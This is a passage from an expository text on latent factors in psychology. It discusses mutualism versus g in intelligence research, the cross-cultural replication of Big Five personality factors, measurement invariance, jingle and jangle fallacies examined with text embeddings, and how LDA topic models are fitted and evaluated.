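In a network model of intelligence, abilities correlate because they affect one another. A child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to learn strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) models this mutual help with equations that biologists apply to species living together. The paper compares the mind to a lake. If lakes with clear water also have more fish and more kinds of plants, ecologists don't have to posit a general lake factor, because all three may support one another.

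Let x<sub>i</sub> be the level of mental process i. It grows according to

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>

The first part is ordinary limited growth. The process grows at a rate set by a<sub>i</sub> and slows as it approaches K<sub>i</sub>, the limit set by its own resources, such as the size of the relevant brain system. The second part is the help it gets from the other processes, and M<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly process j helps. The values of a and K differ between people, but M is the same for everyone.

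Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> and multiplying by K<sub>i</sub> gives x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>. For all the processes together this is x = K + Mx, so

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

In their main simulation, van der Maas and colleagues used 16 processes and 1,000 people, drew each person's 16 resources independently, and set every M<sub>ij</sub> to 0.05. In that case the formula simplifies to

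x<sub>i</sub> = (K<sub>i</sub> + 0.2S) / 1.05

where S is the sum of the person's 16 resources. The resources average 3, so S averages 48 and the processes level off at about 12, four times as high as they would without help.

The correlations follow from the same line. Apart from the division by 1.05, each process contains 1.2 of its own resource and 0.2 of each of the other 15. If each resource has variance 1, the variance of a process is 1.2² + 15 × 0.2² = 2.04, and the covariance of two processes is 2 × 1.2 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.2² = 1.04. Their correlation is therefore 1.04/2.04, or 0.51, even though the resources are uncorrelated. In the simulation, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well.

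S is a total of 16 unrelated quantities, so it is different from g, though a defender of g might say the two are the same. One person may have a high total because of exceptional memory, another because of exceptional language, and a third because none of the 16 is weak. S is therefore a formative construct in the sense described earlier, and no study of the brain would find a single quantity corresponding to it.

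We can't distinguish this version from g by how well each fits the data. When every pair of processes correlates 0.51, a single factor on which each process loads 0.71 (√0.51) reproduces the correlations exactly. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the two models are statistically equivalent in this case, with the same predicted correlations and the same number of parameters. Other versions, such as one in which the helpful links form a circle, are not equivalent to any factor model. When van der Maas and colleagues made help stronger within four groups of processes (0.08) than between groups (0.02), the simulation produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them, which is closer to the pattern found in real test batteries.

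A weakness of the simple version is that its correlations are very sensitive to M. The formula gives correlations of only 0.14 if every M is 0.03, but 0.99 if every M is 0.065, and from about 0.067 upwards the processes grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues used 0.065 in one run to make g appear early in childhood and then stay stable, as they think it probably does. Apart from measurement error, each adult in that run would have nearly the same score on every test. A network with unequal links may avoid this, but then researchers have to find out what the links are.

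The mutualism model can account for test scores becoming more stable with age, but so can a g-like model, so this doesn't favour mutualism. In a study published in 1949, children's scores in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their scores at 18. In the mutualism model, early scores depend on starting values and growth rates, which don't appear in the formula for the final level. But van der Maas and colleagues found the same rise in stability when they simulated a g-like model, with correlated resources and no mutual help, because the rise comes from limited growth.

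### Agreement between test batteries

Shalizi also argued that psychologists design intelligence tests to correlate with existing ones, which would make a general factor inevitable. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* gives good evidence against this. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine broad abilities, yet most of the subtests loaded more strongly on g than on any other factor. Jean Piaget invented his tasks to study stages of childhood and had no interest in ranking children. When researchers gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children, all 27 loaded on a general factor, with loadings between 0.32 and 0.80. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, people took 42 tests from three separately designed batteries, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive.

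J. P. Guilford, who believed there were as many as 160 separate abilities, reported that up to a quarter of the correlations in his data were indistinguishable from zero. But his subjects were mostly university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and this lowers correlations. When a later reanalysis corrected for this and other distortions, all the correlations were positive.

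Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) used the Minnesota data to extract a g from each of the three batteries, and could not statistically distinguish one g from another. A second sample gave the same result in 2008. This strong convergent evidence rules out the idea that each battery creates its own g. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* also takes it as evidence against Thomson, arguing that if he were right, different tests would sample different abilities and so produce different factors.

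That conclusion doesn't follow. In Shalizi's simulation, every test draws on a random selection of the same 500 shared abilities, so the product rule holds between tests from different batteries as well as within a battery. A joint analysis would find two g factors that correlate almost perfectly. Mutualism with equal links gives the same result, because one factor fits all 16 processes and any two sets of eight will therefore have the same g. The agreement between batteries is, however, evidence against a version of sampling in which different batteries draw on different parts of the mind.

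### Measuring the same people twice

The theories differ more in what they predict about change. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a reasoning test in which they completed visual patterns. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took the tests again. The model for reasoning was

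change in reasoning = β × earlier reasoning + γ × earlier vocabulary

with a matching equation for vocabulary. If g does all the work, vocabulary and reasoning don't influence each other directly. Raymond Cattell's investment theory, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, has an influence from reasoning to vocabulary only. Mutualism has both.

Both influences were positive, with standardized coefficients of 0.20 for earlier vocabulary on gains in reasoning and 0.14 for earlier reasoning on gains in vocabulary. The misfit statistic was 0.13 for mutualism, 26.3 for investment and 30.1 for g, where a correct model would average 2 or 3. By another measure, which penalizes extra parameters, mutualism was about 20 million times more likely to be the best of the three.

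This is the most direct evidence for mutualism, but positive coefficients can also appear when neither ability influences the other. Suppose both tests measure a fixed g, with random error that varies as much as g does, and nobody's ability changes. The best prediction of a person's second reasoning score is a third of their first reasoning score plus a third of their first vocabulary score, with all scores measured from the average. The predicted change in reasoning is then −⅔ × first reasoning score + ⅓ × first vocabulary score. The vocabulary coefficient is positive because the vocabulary score helps correct for error in the first reasoning score, even though vocabulary has no effect on reasoning.

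The real tests have much less error than that, with reliabilities of about 0.9. Kievit and colleagues also fitted a g model directly, and it fitted less well than the mutualism model. Mutualism led by 29 points on one standard criterion when the g model let age affect scores only through g, and by 7 when age could also affect each test directly. A 7-point lead still favours mutualism, but it is much weaker evidence than odds of 20 million to one.

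Two tests are also very few for extracting g, and two occasions can't reveal much about how abilities grow. A person with a large vocabulary might take harder classes, which would improve reasoning without vocabulary helping directly. Kievit and colleagues think it most likely that g and mutualism operate together, with mutual help enlarging differences that exist from early childhood. The strongest form of mutualism predicts that g strengthens with age, but a study they cite found no clear increase.

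### Networks fitted to Wechsler scores

Other researchers have compared the theories using scores from a single occasion. In a fitted network, two tests are linked if their scores still correlate after controlling for all the other tests. *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models* (Kan, de Jonge and colleagues, 2020) fitted networks and factor models to data from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The results favoured a network over a model with g at the top, and the network replicated across standardization samples, the large groups that publishers use to set a test's norms.

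The replication matters because an analyst normally finds a network by dropping weak links until it fits the data, while the factor model comes from theory. A network could fit better just because it is more flexible, but that advantage should shrink in a new sample. Even so, a link is only the correlation that remains between two tests after accounting for the others, and it has no direction. Vocabulary may help comprehension, comprehension may help vocabulary, or a narrower verbal ability that the factor model describes badly may affect both. The result is stronger evidence against one particular hierarchy of factors than for the idea that abilities help one another.

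### Brain lesions

Damage to a small part of the brain comes closer to an experiment. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the Structure of Human Cognitive Ability Using Evidence Obtained from the Impact of Brain Lesions over Abilities*, used such damage to compare models that fit the correlations about equally well. They concluded that focal lesions to the cortex impair some abilities and leave others intact, even abilities that correlate with the impaired ones in healthy people. Strokes are less precise than experiments on neural networks, where a researcher can choose exactly which variable to change.

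Mutualism seems to predict that damage to one ability will lower the others too. In the version with 16 processes, lowering one resource by 1 lowers its own process by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19. Protzko and Colom judged that mutualism and most sampling models were inconsistent with local deficits. They thought the best-supported models were Thomson's original bonds model and a "bifactor" model, in which g and the narrower abilities act on the tests separately, so that damage to a narrow ability can leave g unchanged. Thomson's model allows local deficits because many abilities can serve only one test. In Shalizi's simulation, 2,266 of the 2,766 abilities did.

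Van der Maas and colleagues had replied to this kind of objection in 2006. In their model, the correlations arise because processes support one another during development. A child may need short-term memory to learn a skill but later perform it automatically, so an adult who loses short-term memory can keep the skill. This is plausible, but it means that adult lesions can't test the theory and that the steady-state formula no longer describes what happens when an adult's resources change. Lesions in early childhood would be a better test. Kievit and colleagues also suggest that mutual support may help to maintain abilities in old age. If it does, damage to one ability in older patients should spread to others.

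Some lesions do have broad effects. In *Multivariate Lesion-Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability and Its Psychometric Constituents* (2020), Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues studied 402 people with lasting focal brain damage. Low g was most strongly associated with damage to a place deep in the left hemisphere where several bundles of nerve fibres meet. A map made from these patients predicted g in 101 new stroke patients, and the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.42. In their statistical model, g was indistinguishable from working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

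Van der Maas and colleagues wrote that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. Working memory is a weak candidate here because it is itself a factor extracted from some of the tests. Van der Maas and colleagues also showed by simulation that a process can have a high loading on g either because it influences many others or because many others influence it. The location of the damage is also ambiguous, since cutting the fibres that connect many regions would impair many tests whether or not those regions share a common cause. The lesion evidence therefore counts against models in which every ability continually depends on all the rest, but it is consistent with both g and some of its rivals.

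### Genes

Twin studies consistently find that scores on g are heritable, meaning that genetic differences between people account for part of the differences in their scores. Shalizi argues that this does not support the claim that g is a cause. Height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so their sum is too, even though it is meaningless. Likewise, if Thomson's independent abilities are heritable, the g calculated from them will be too.

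It is more informative to compare two models of how genes could affect a set of tests. In a common-pathway model, genes and environment both act on g, and g acts on the tests. Genetic and environmental influences must then have the same pattern across the tests, because both act through g. In an independent-pathway model, they affect the tests separately and can have different patterns. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on General Cognitive Ability* (Panizzon et al., 2014) compared such models using data from middle-aged male twins. A hierarchy with g at the top fit the data best, and the heritability of g was 86 per cent.

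This was a risky prediction, and it held for g, but mutualism can produce the same result. If genes and environment both act on the 16 independent resources, the links between processes spread both kinds of influence in the same way, and if the links are all equal, the common-pathway model fits exactly.

DNA studies can look at particular genetic variants. De la Fuente and colleagues (2021), in *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing across Diverse Cognitive Traits Inferred from Molecular Data*, analysed seven cognitive tests, with samples ranging from about 11,000 to over 330,000 people. One genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variance in a test, with a range of 9 to 95 per cent across the tests. They also distinguished places in the genome with effects on many tests from places associated with particular tests.

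The broad effects could arise because some genes act through g, or because some genes affect many abilities separately. The pattern of a variant's effects should help to distinguish these explanations, by the same reasoning as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test. A variant that acts only through g must affect each test score in proportion to that test's loading on g. In the mutualism model with equal links, a variant that acts on one resource should affect that resource's process six times as much as each of the other processes.

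Mutualism also does not easily explain Jensen's report that tests with higher loadings on g tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic parts of the resources correlate slightly, between 0.01 and 0.09. They admit that even such small correlations undermine the idea that g comes from mutual help alone.

### Prediction and cause

Psychologists on both sides use g for prediction. Kievit and colleagues, whose results favour mutualism, describe its predictive ability as remarkable and list health, income, mortality and educational attainment among the outcomes it predicts. Shalizi thinks people often exaggerate its predictive power but does not object to this use. Van der Maas and colleagues recommend g as an index for prediction, as long as nobody assumes it corresponds to a single process.

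Writers easily go from saying that g predicts an outcome to saying that g causes it. *More Than General Intelligence*, a study of ten vocational aptitude tests in two large American samples, starts from the premise that g is known to "shape" socioeconomic status. If g is a common cause, raising it would raise performance on every test that depends on it, and perhaps income too. If g is an index, the effect on income would depend on which abilities improved. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that training working memory may do little to raise general intelligence, even though the two correlate highly.

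## Personality dimensions and the naming of factors

Intelligence tests have right answers, but most personality questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, so the factors depend on what people take the words to mean. The best-known personality factors began with a list of nearly 18,000 terms for describing people, which Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert took from an English dictionary in 1936. The idea behind such lists is that speakers coin a word for any difference between people that matters to them. Raymond Cattell reduced the list to a few dozen traits, and in 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reported that ratings on these traits gave the same five factors in several groups of people.

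Psychologists now call them the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) and openness to experience. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae later measured much the same dimensions with questionnaires made of whole sentences, and their version is called the Five-Factor Model.

### Choosing the items

Word lists and questionnaires do not always give the same factors. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, note that translated questionnaires produced a neuroticism factor in Italy, but analyses of Italian trait words did not. Openness is missing from several languages' word lists, and a study in China found a "tradition" factor outside the five. McCrae and Costa reply that languages lack adjectives for some traits, so a dictionary is an incomplete list of them. They may be right, but psychologists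 chose the standard questionnaire items largely because those items measured the five factors well in earlier samples. If a translated questionnaire gives the five factors in a new country, its items group together there too, but a locally compiled list of traits might have given different factors.

Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee argue for six factors, based on word lists from several languages. Their model, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, which contrasts sincere and modest people with sly and greedy ones. A list with few words for honesty could not have produced this factor, because a factor needs several items that depend on it. HEXACO also rotates some of the axes, so that a hot temper, which is part of neuroticism in the Big Five, counts as low agreeableness. Hans Eysenck thought three factors were enough. *Personality traits across countries* cites studies that could replicate only three,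 called affiliation, order and dynamism.

### The Tsimane

Nearly all of these studies tested people who could read, and many tested students. Gurven and colleagues tested the five factors among the Tsimane, about 10,000 people who forage and grow crops in lowland Bolivia. Only a quarter of the adults can read. A Tsimane research assistant read 43 translated items from the Big Five Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, to 632 adults in 28 villages. The adults answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings.

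The items meant to measure the same trait did not correlate strongly with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which rises as these correlations strengthen, ranged from 0.31 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness, below the customary minimum of 0.70.

Gurven and colleagues then compared the factors with those of American students, using the congruence coefficient. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the loadings of item i on a factor in the two samples, it is

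φ = Σa<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> / √(Σa<sub>i</sub>² × Σb<sub>i</sub>²)

The congruence coefficient equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. The researchers first rotated the Tsimane factors to match the American ones as closely as possible. This is fair because factor analysis does not determine a unique rotation, but it favors a match. Even so, the average congruence was 0.62, below the usual standard of 0.90. Dropping the 16 reverse-worded items, such as "is shy" for extraversion, raised it to 0.76. The model did not fit better among people who had been to school or spoke Spanish. When 430 adults described their spouses instead of themselves, congruence fell to 0.56.

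The discriminant evidence was also poor. After each interview, the assistant rated how shy the person had seemed. Extraversion scores correlated with these ratings at −0.58, as they should, but openness correlated at −0.51, agreeableness at −0.50 and conscientiousness at −0.43. The assistant had also asked the questions, so his manner with each person may have affected both the answers and the ratings.

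The number of factors in the Tsimane data depends on the rule for counting them. Keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1, as Tom Swift did with his metal blocks, gives 11, but the same rule would give about 20 for random numbers for 632 people and 43 items. Analysts also plot the eigenvalues in descending order and look for the point where they level off. Gurven and colleagues thought this plot suggested one factor in the self-descriptions and two in the spouses' ratings. Parallel analysis, which keeps components whose eigenvalues exceed those from random numbers, would keep at least three in the self-descriptions. The first two eigenvalues are about 8.9 and 2.2 and the next three average 1.75, while the largest from random numbers would be about 1.6.

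Gurven and colleagues settled on two factors, because only the first two had items that went together well. They named them prosociality and industriousness.

### Surveys in 23 countries

The Tsimane might be an exception, or the translation might have failed. In *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019) collected 29 surveys of 94,751 respondents in 23 low- and middle-income countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They could compare the same 15 items, three for each trait, in 23 data sets. Average congruence with an American sample was 0.73, and in only two data sets did every item load most strongly on its intended factor. One of those two came from a mostly urban survey in Bolivia, where the Tsimane live.

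Laajaj and colleagues also had answers from 198,356 people in 14 of these countries who had taken the test on a website out of curiosity. In these data the average congruence was 0.90, and all 15 items loaded on the expected factors in 10 of the 14 countries. They concluded that cultural differences are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor survey results.

Laajaj and colleagues looked for other reasons. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, even when two statements contradict each other. The researchers found 17 cases in which an item correlated negatively with others meant to measure the same trait, but only one after correcting for this tendency. In Kenya, where they had assigned interviewers at random, the interviewer's identity explained an average of 9 per cent of the variation in trait scores, compared with 3 per cent in Colombia. Education also differed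 between the samples, since 81 per cent of the website's users had been to college, compared with only 25 per cent of the people in the main group of surveys. But restricting those surveys to people with some college education left congruence at 0.73.

These results make bad measurement a likely explanation, but they do not rule out culture. People who look up a personality test and take it in English, Spanish, German or Dutch may differ from their neighbours in outlook as well as schooling. Language alone can't explain the gap, because it is just as large in Colombia, where people could use Spanish both times. Laajaj and colleagues allow that the five factors "may well be universal" and hard to detect with such surveys. That is possible, but universality is difficult to test if every failure to find the factors can be blamed on the survey.

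In American studies, conscientiousness is among the traits that best predict earnings, but it was not a significant predictor of income in 10 of the 14 countries that Laajaj and colleagues checked. An economist could easily conclude that hard work doesn't raise income in those 10 countries, even though the conscientiousness items may not have measured conscientiousness there.

### Measurement invariance

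A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way in different populations, or at different times. To state this exactly, we can add a constant to the factor model for each item:

x<sub>i</sub> = τ<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>f + e<sub>i</sub>

Here τ<sub>i</sub> (tau) is the average answer of people whose factor score is zero. Researchers test for invariance in three steps:

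- Configural invariance means that the same items load on the same factors in each population.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings λ<sub>i</sub> are equal too.
- Scalar invariance means that the constants τ<sub>i</sub> are also equal.

Suppose "I am talkative" has a loading of 0.6 in two countries, but its constant is 3.4 in one and 3.0 in the other, where people think it rude to claim attention. Two equally extraverted people, one from each country, will differ by 0.4 on the item. A researcher who overlooks this will infer a difference of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, in extraversion.

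Scalar invariance therefore implies the proportional gaps of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, with country in place of death.

The Tsimane data fail at the first step. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study of large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries. A short Big Five questionnaire reached configural and metric invariance in that study, but not full scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore compare how extraversion relates to income in each country, for example, but they can't soundly rank the countries by how extraverted people are. Invariance also doesn't show that a factor is a real cause, because people in every country can share the same habit of answering questions.

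### Causes or networks

McCrae and Costa interpret the factors as real. In their Five-Factor Theory, as *If Gordon Allport was right* describes it, each person has "basic tendencies" that nobody can measure directly. Any one questionnaire answer also reflects habits and circumstances, but these should cancel out when a psychologist adds up many answers. Allport had objected that such common traits describe an average person rather than any actual individual.

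If the tendencies are biological, the five factors should appear in genetic data as well as in questionnaire answers. *Personality traits across countries* cites a study that found nearly the same five-factor genetic structure in Japan, Germany and Canada. But Gurven and colleagues cite another in which two independent genetic dimensions were needed to explain the variation in each factor. This second result doesn't fit the idea that each factor is one inherited quantity, though two sets of genes could still act through a single system in the brain.

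*Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium* (Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2012) proposes a network model instead. In this model, "I like people" and "I like to go to parties" correlate because someone who dislikes people will not enjoy a party. Extraversion is a name for a group of feelings, thoughts and habits that sustain one another, much as abilities do in the mutualism model of intelligence. A network can also explain why the factors might differ between societies. Gurven and colleagues discuss Daniel Nettle's suggestion that ambition and sociability go together because sociable people benefit more from ambition. In societies where they don't, the two traits need not go together.

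In a reply, Wilt et al. (2012) agree that nobody should reify factors. They object that Cramer and colleagues overlook biological theories, such as Eysenck's and Jeffrey Gray's, which attribute the main traits to particular brain systems. This is a good objection, because such theories make predictions that the factor analysis did not supply. Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012), in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*, welcome the network approach but think it requires organizing constructs such as needs. A need for company might explain why someone likes both people and parties, which would bring back something like a common cause within the network.

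### Jingle and jangle

Even if psychologists agreed on what produces a factor, they would still have to name it. Among the Tsimane, the factor that Gurven and colleagues called prosociality also had high loadings for "original" and "ingenious". In 2018, van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, including Gurven and von Rueden, reanalysed the Tsimane data in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* They interpreted the answers as evidence of a single general factor, which they took to reflect "social effectiveness".

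The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley described in 1927, is assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ.

Depression scales are an example of jingle. In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017), Eiko Fried listed every symptom in seven common scales and found 52. He compared each pair of scales using the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms two scales share divided by the number that appear in either. If two scales have 20 symptoms each and share 10, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The average was 0.36, so a typical pair shares only about half its symptoms. Forty per cent of the symptoms appeared in only one scale, and 12 per cent, or about six, appeared in all seven.

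Two scales can differ in content and still measure the same construct, just as two vocabulary tests can have no words in common. The correlation between them is better evidence of whether they do. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh (2022), in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, report that depression scales often correlate at only about 0.5, and regularly much less. If two scales each had a reliability of 0.85, random error would reduce a perfect correlation only to 0.85. Some of the remaining gap arises because patients fill in some scales and clinicians fill in others.

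The scales also had different purposes. Max Hamilton designed his for hospital patients already diagnosed with severe depression, and it relies on signs such as weight loss and slowed speech. Another scale, the CES-D, was designed to screen the general public, and its items include feeling lonely or bothered. Drug trials mostly use clinicians' ratings, while trials of behavioural treatments mostly use patients' own. Clinicians' ratings tend to show larger improvements, so a drug could look better than a behavioural treatment just because of the scale used.

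Grit is the standard example of jangle. Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced it in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, distinct from conscientiousness. But the grit questionnaire has items such as "I am diligent" and "I finish whatever I begin", and the conscientiousness scale of the Big Five Inventory already had an item about perseverance. In *Much ado about grit* (2017), Marcus Credé and colleagues combined 584 results from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between grit and conscientiousness was 0.84.

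This still leaves about 30 per cent of the variance unshared, so the two are not identical. The perseverance items may be the useful part, since Iowa State University (2016), where Credé works, reported that perseverance predicted school grades better than the total grit score did. The analysis also did not confirm that perseverance and steady interests form one higher-order trait. The name "grit" may therefore involve both fallacies, with one part that largely repeats conscientiousness and another that doesn't belong with the first.

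Psychologists have paid more attention to jangle than to jingle. *Beyond redundancy* gives a plausible reason: redundant measures are fairly easy to detect with factor analysis and tests of discriminant validity.

### Looking for mislabelled scales with text embeddings

Nobody can give every pair of questionnaires to thousands of people, so researchers have begun to use language models to compare the questionnaires' wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between embeddings is the cosine, which has the same formula as the congruence coefficient.

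Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, applied this to 459 personality scales from a public collection. They fine-tuned a model on 200,000 pairs of personality items so that the similarity between two items' embeddings would reflect how strongly people's answers to them correlate. For each scale, they averaged the embeddings of its items and embedded its label separately. They treated a pair of scales as a candidate for jingle if the labels were similar (a cosine of at least 0.50) but the items were not (at most 0.37), and as a candidate for jangle if the items were similar (at least 0.64) but the labels were not (at most 0.25).

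This gave 340 candidates for jingle and 164 for jangle. Two scales called "orderliness" had a cosine of only 0.30, because the items in one are about leaving a mess and those in the other are about disliking routine. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale shared seven items. Most of the jingle candidates were looser cases with near-synonymous labels, such as "friendliness" and "amiability". Only about 6 per cent involved scales for the same construct.

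The totals depend on the thresholds, which Wulff and Mata derived from the assumption that the collection contains between 5 and 100 distinct constructs. They call this choice arbitrary but principled, while *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) criticizes the cut-offs as largely arbitrary. Wulff and Mata then grouped the scales into 68 clusters with new labels, which reduced the number of candidate fallacies to 228. They used the same embeddings to form the clusters and to count the fallacies, which makes the reduction less impressive.

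Thresholds can also fail by flagging too little. The software package *semanticfa* (2026) flags two scales if the similarity of their items differs from the similarity of their names by 0.20. It flagged none of the five scales in its worked example, but this means little because all the similarities were high, which made a difference of 0.20 hard to reach.

The measured overlap between questionnaires also depends on how their items are grouped into symptoms. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* used a GPT model to do the grouping in a comparison like Fried's, and found an average overlap of 0.57 for adult depression questionnaires, compared with his 0.36. The choice of questionnaires may explain part of the difference. But broader symptom groups also tend to produce more overlap, and researchers have no agreed list of symptoms to settle how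 broad the groups should be.

Embeddings can find duplicated items, misleading labels and pairs of scales worth testing together. They can also partly predict people's answers. Wulff and Mata used them to predict the strength of correlations between scales, but not whether those correlations were positive or negative. For questionnaires left out of the training, the predicted strengths had a correlation of about 0.63 with the real ones, which accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the variation.

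But similar wording is weak evidence of a shared construct. *What are we really measuring?* argues that wording can itself produce factors, because people give similar answers to similar sentences. If so, the embeddings and the factor analysis would agree because both depend on the same words, so their agreement would not be independent evidence about the people. A second method, such as observing what people do, would provide that evidence. Researchers often skip this step. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 influential papers that propose text-based measures of social constructs and found that only one had fully established agreement with an independent instrument.

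The same words can also relate to each other differently in different populations. The Big Five Inventory treats "talkative" and "reserved" as opposite ends of extraversion, but among the Tsimane both had loadings of about 0.63 on the same factor, probably because people understood "reserved" to mean not boastful. An embedding of the English items can't show this difference, because it gives the two words the same similarity whoever answers the questionnaire.

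## Topic models of text

The wording of questions can interfere with what personality researchers want to learn about people, but for researchers who study speeches, newspapers or court records, the words are the data. A topic model infers latent factors, called topics, from how often words appear in each document of a collection. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003).

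### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A document is a mixture of topics. The model treats each document as if someone had produced it like this:

1. Choose the number of words.
2. Choose the share of each topic, such as 80 per cent sport and 20 per cent politics, at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution for shares that add up to one.
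3. For each word, pick a topic at random according to the shares, then pick a word at random from that topic.

Nobody writes this way, and the model ignores word order. But it gives a simple formula for how often word w should appear in document d:

p(w | d) = Σ<sub>k</sub> θ<sub>dk</sub>β<sub>kw</sub>

Here θ<sub>dk</sub> is the share of topic k in the document and β<sub>kw</sub> is the probability of the word in that topic. The shares resemble factor scores and the word probabilities resemble loadings, but none can be negative. The analyst chooses the number of topics.

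Here are two topics with a vocabulary of five words.

| Word | Sport | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.4 | 0 |
| match | 0.4 | 0 |
| vote | 0 | 0.4 |
| law | 0 | 0.4 |
| race | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose we have three documents: "goal match race goal", "vote law race vote" and "goal vote race law". To infer the topics behind the words, we have to reason backwards. Only "race" is ambiguous. If every split between sport and politics was equally likely before we saw the words, the probability that "race" came from the sport topic is

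(1 + number of other words from sport) / (2 + number of other words)

This gives 4/5 in the first document, 1/5 in the second and 2/5 in the third. These equal the estimated shares of sport in the three documents.

In practice the topics are unknown too. The software starts with a guess at the topics, estimates the shares, and then uses those shares to revise the topics. In our example, the software assigns the sport topic three uses of "goal", one of "match" and 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4 uses of "race", or 5.4 words in total. The new probability of "goal" in that topic is 3/5.4, or 0.56. The software repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, and the final topics can depend on the first guess.

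Different topics can also fit equally well. Suppose the sport topic becomes a blend of 90 per cent sport and 10 per cent politics, and the politics topic becomes the reverse. If the first topic's shares in the three documents change from 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.875, 0.125 and 0.375, the formula gives the same word frequencies. This problem is closely related to rotation indeterminacy. The predicted frequencies give no reason to prefer either pair of topics, though the Dirichlet assumption may favour one.

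Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news articles and named some of them. The topic they called "Education" has "school", "students" and "teachers" at the top, but its fifteen most probable words also include "Haiti", "Manigat" and "Namphy". Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were presidents of Haiti in 1988, so the label describes most of the list but not all of it. Many later users have claimed more for topics than Blei and colleagues did, who wrote in a footnote that they make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in representing probabilities of words.

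### Intrusion tests

Researchers at first judged topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, which is the probability that a fitted model gives to documents it has not seen. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether models that predict better also have topics that make more sense to people. They devised two tasks:

- In word intrusion, a person sees the five most probable words of a topic and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and has to find the intruder. Most people can pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, pig and cow.
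- In topic intrusion, a person sees the title and opening sentences of a document with four topics. Three are the document's main topics according to the model, and the fourth is an intruder.

Chang and colleagues fitted three models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Eight people did each task. In some topics, such as one with "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", everyone spotted the intruder, a word that didn't come from the topic. But in a topic with "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of the eight people chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words.

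The correlated topic model, a variant of LDA in which some topics tend to occur together, usually predicted best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each unseen word about 4 per cent more probability than LDA did. Yet people did worst with its topics on both tasks. Chang and colleagues suggest that the word task may have been unfair to this model, because an intruder could come from a closely related topic. But the negative relationship also appeared more broadly, as increasing the number of topics tended to improve prediction and make intruding words harder to find.

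A better fit doesn't make topics easier to understand. Intrusion tests show that people recognize a category, but not that the category is important in the documents. A real topic can also fail the test. In a later study of *New York Times* articles, one topic had the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed", "broker" and "weeks", and only 23 per cent of people found the intruder. These words are typical of the newspaper's property listings, although they look unrelated out of context.

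### Automated coherence scores

That example comes from Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* They were examining coherence scores, which researchers had adopted because paying people to judge topics is slow and expensive. The most common score is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is

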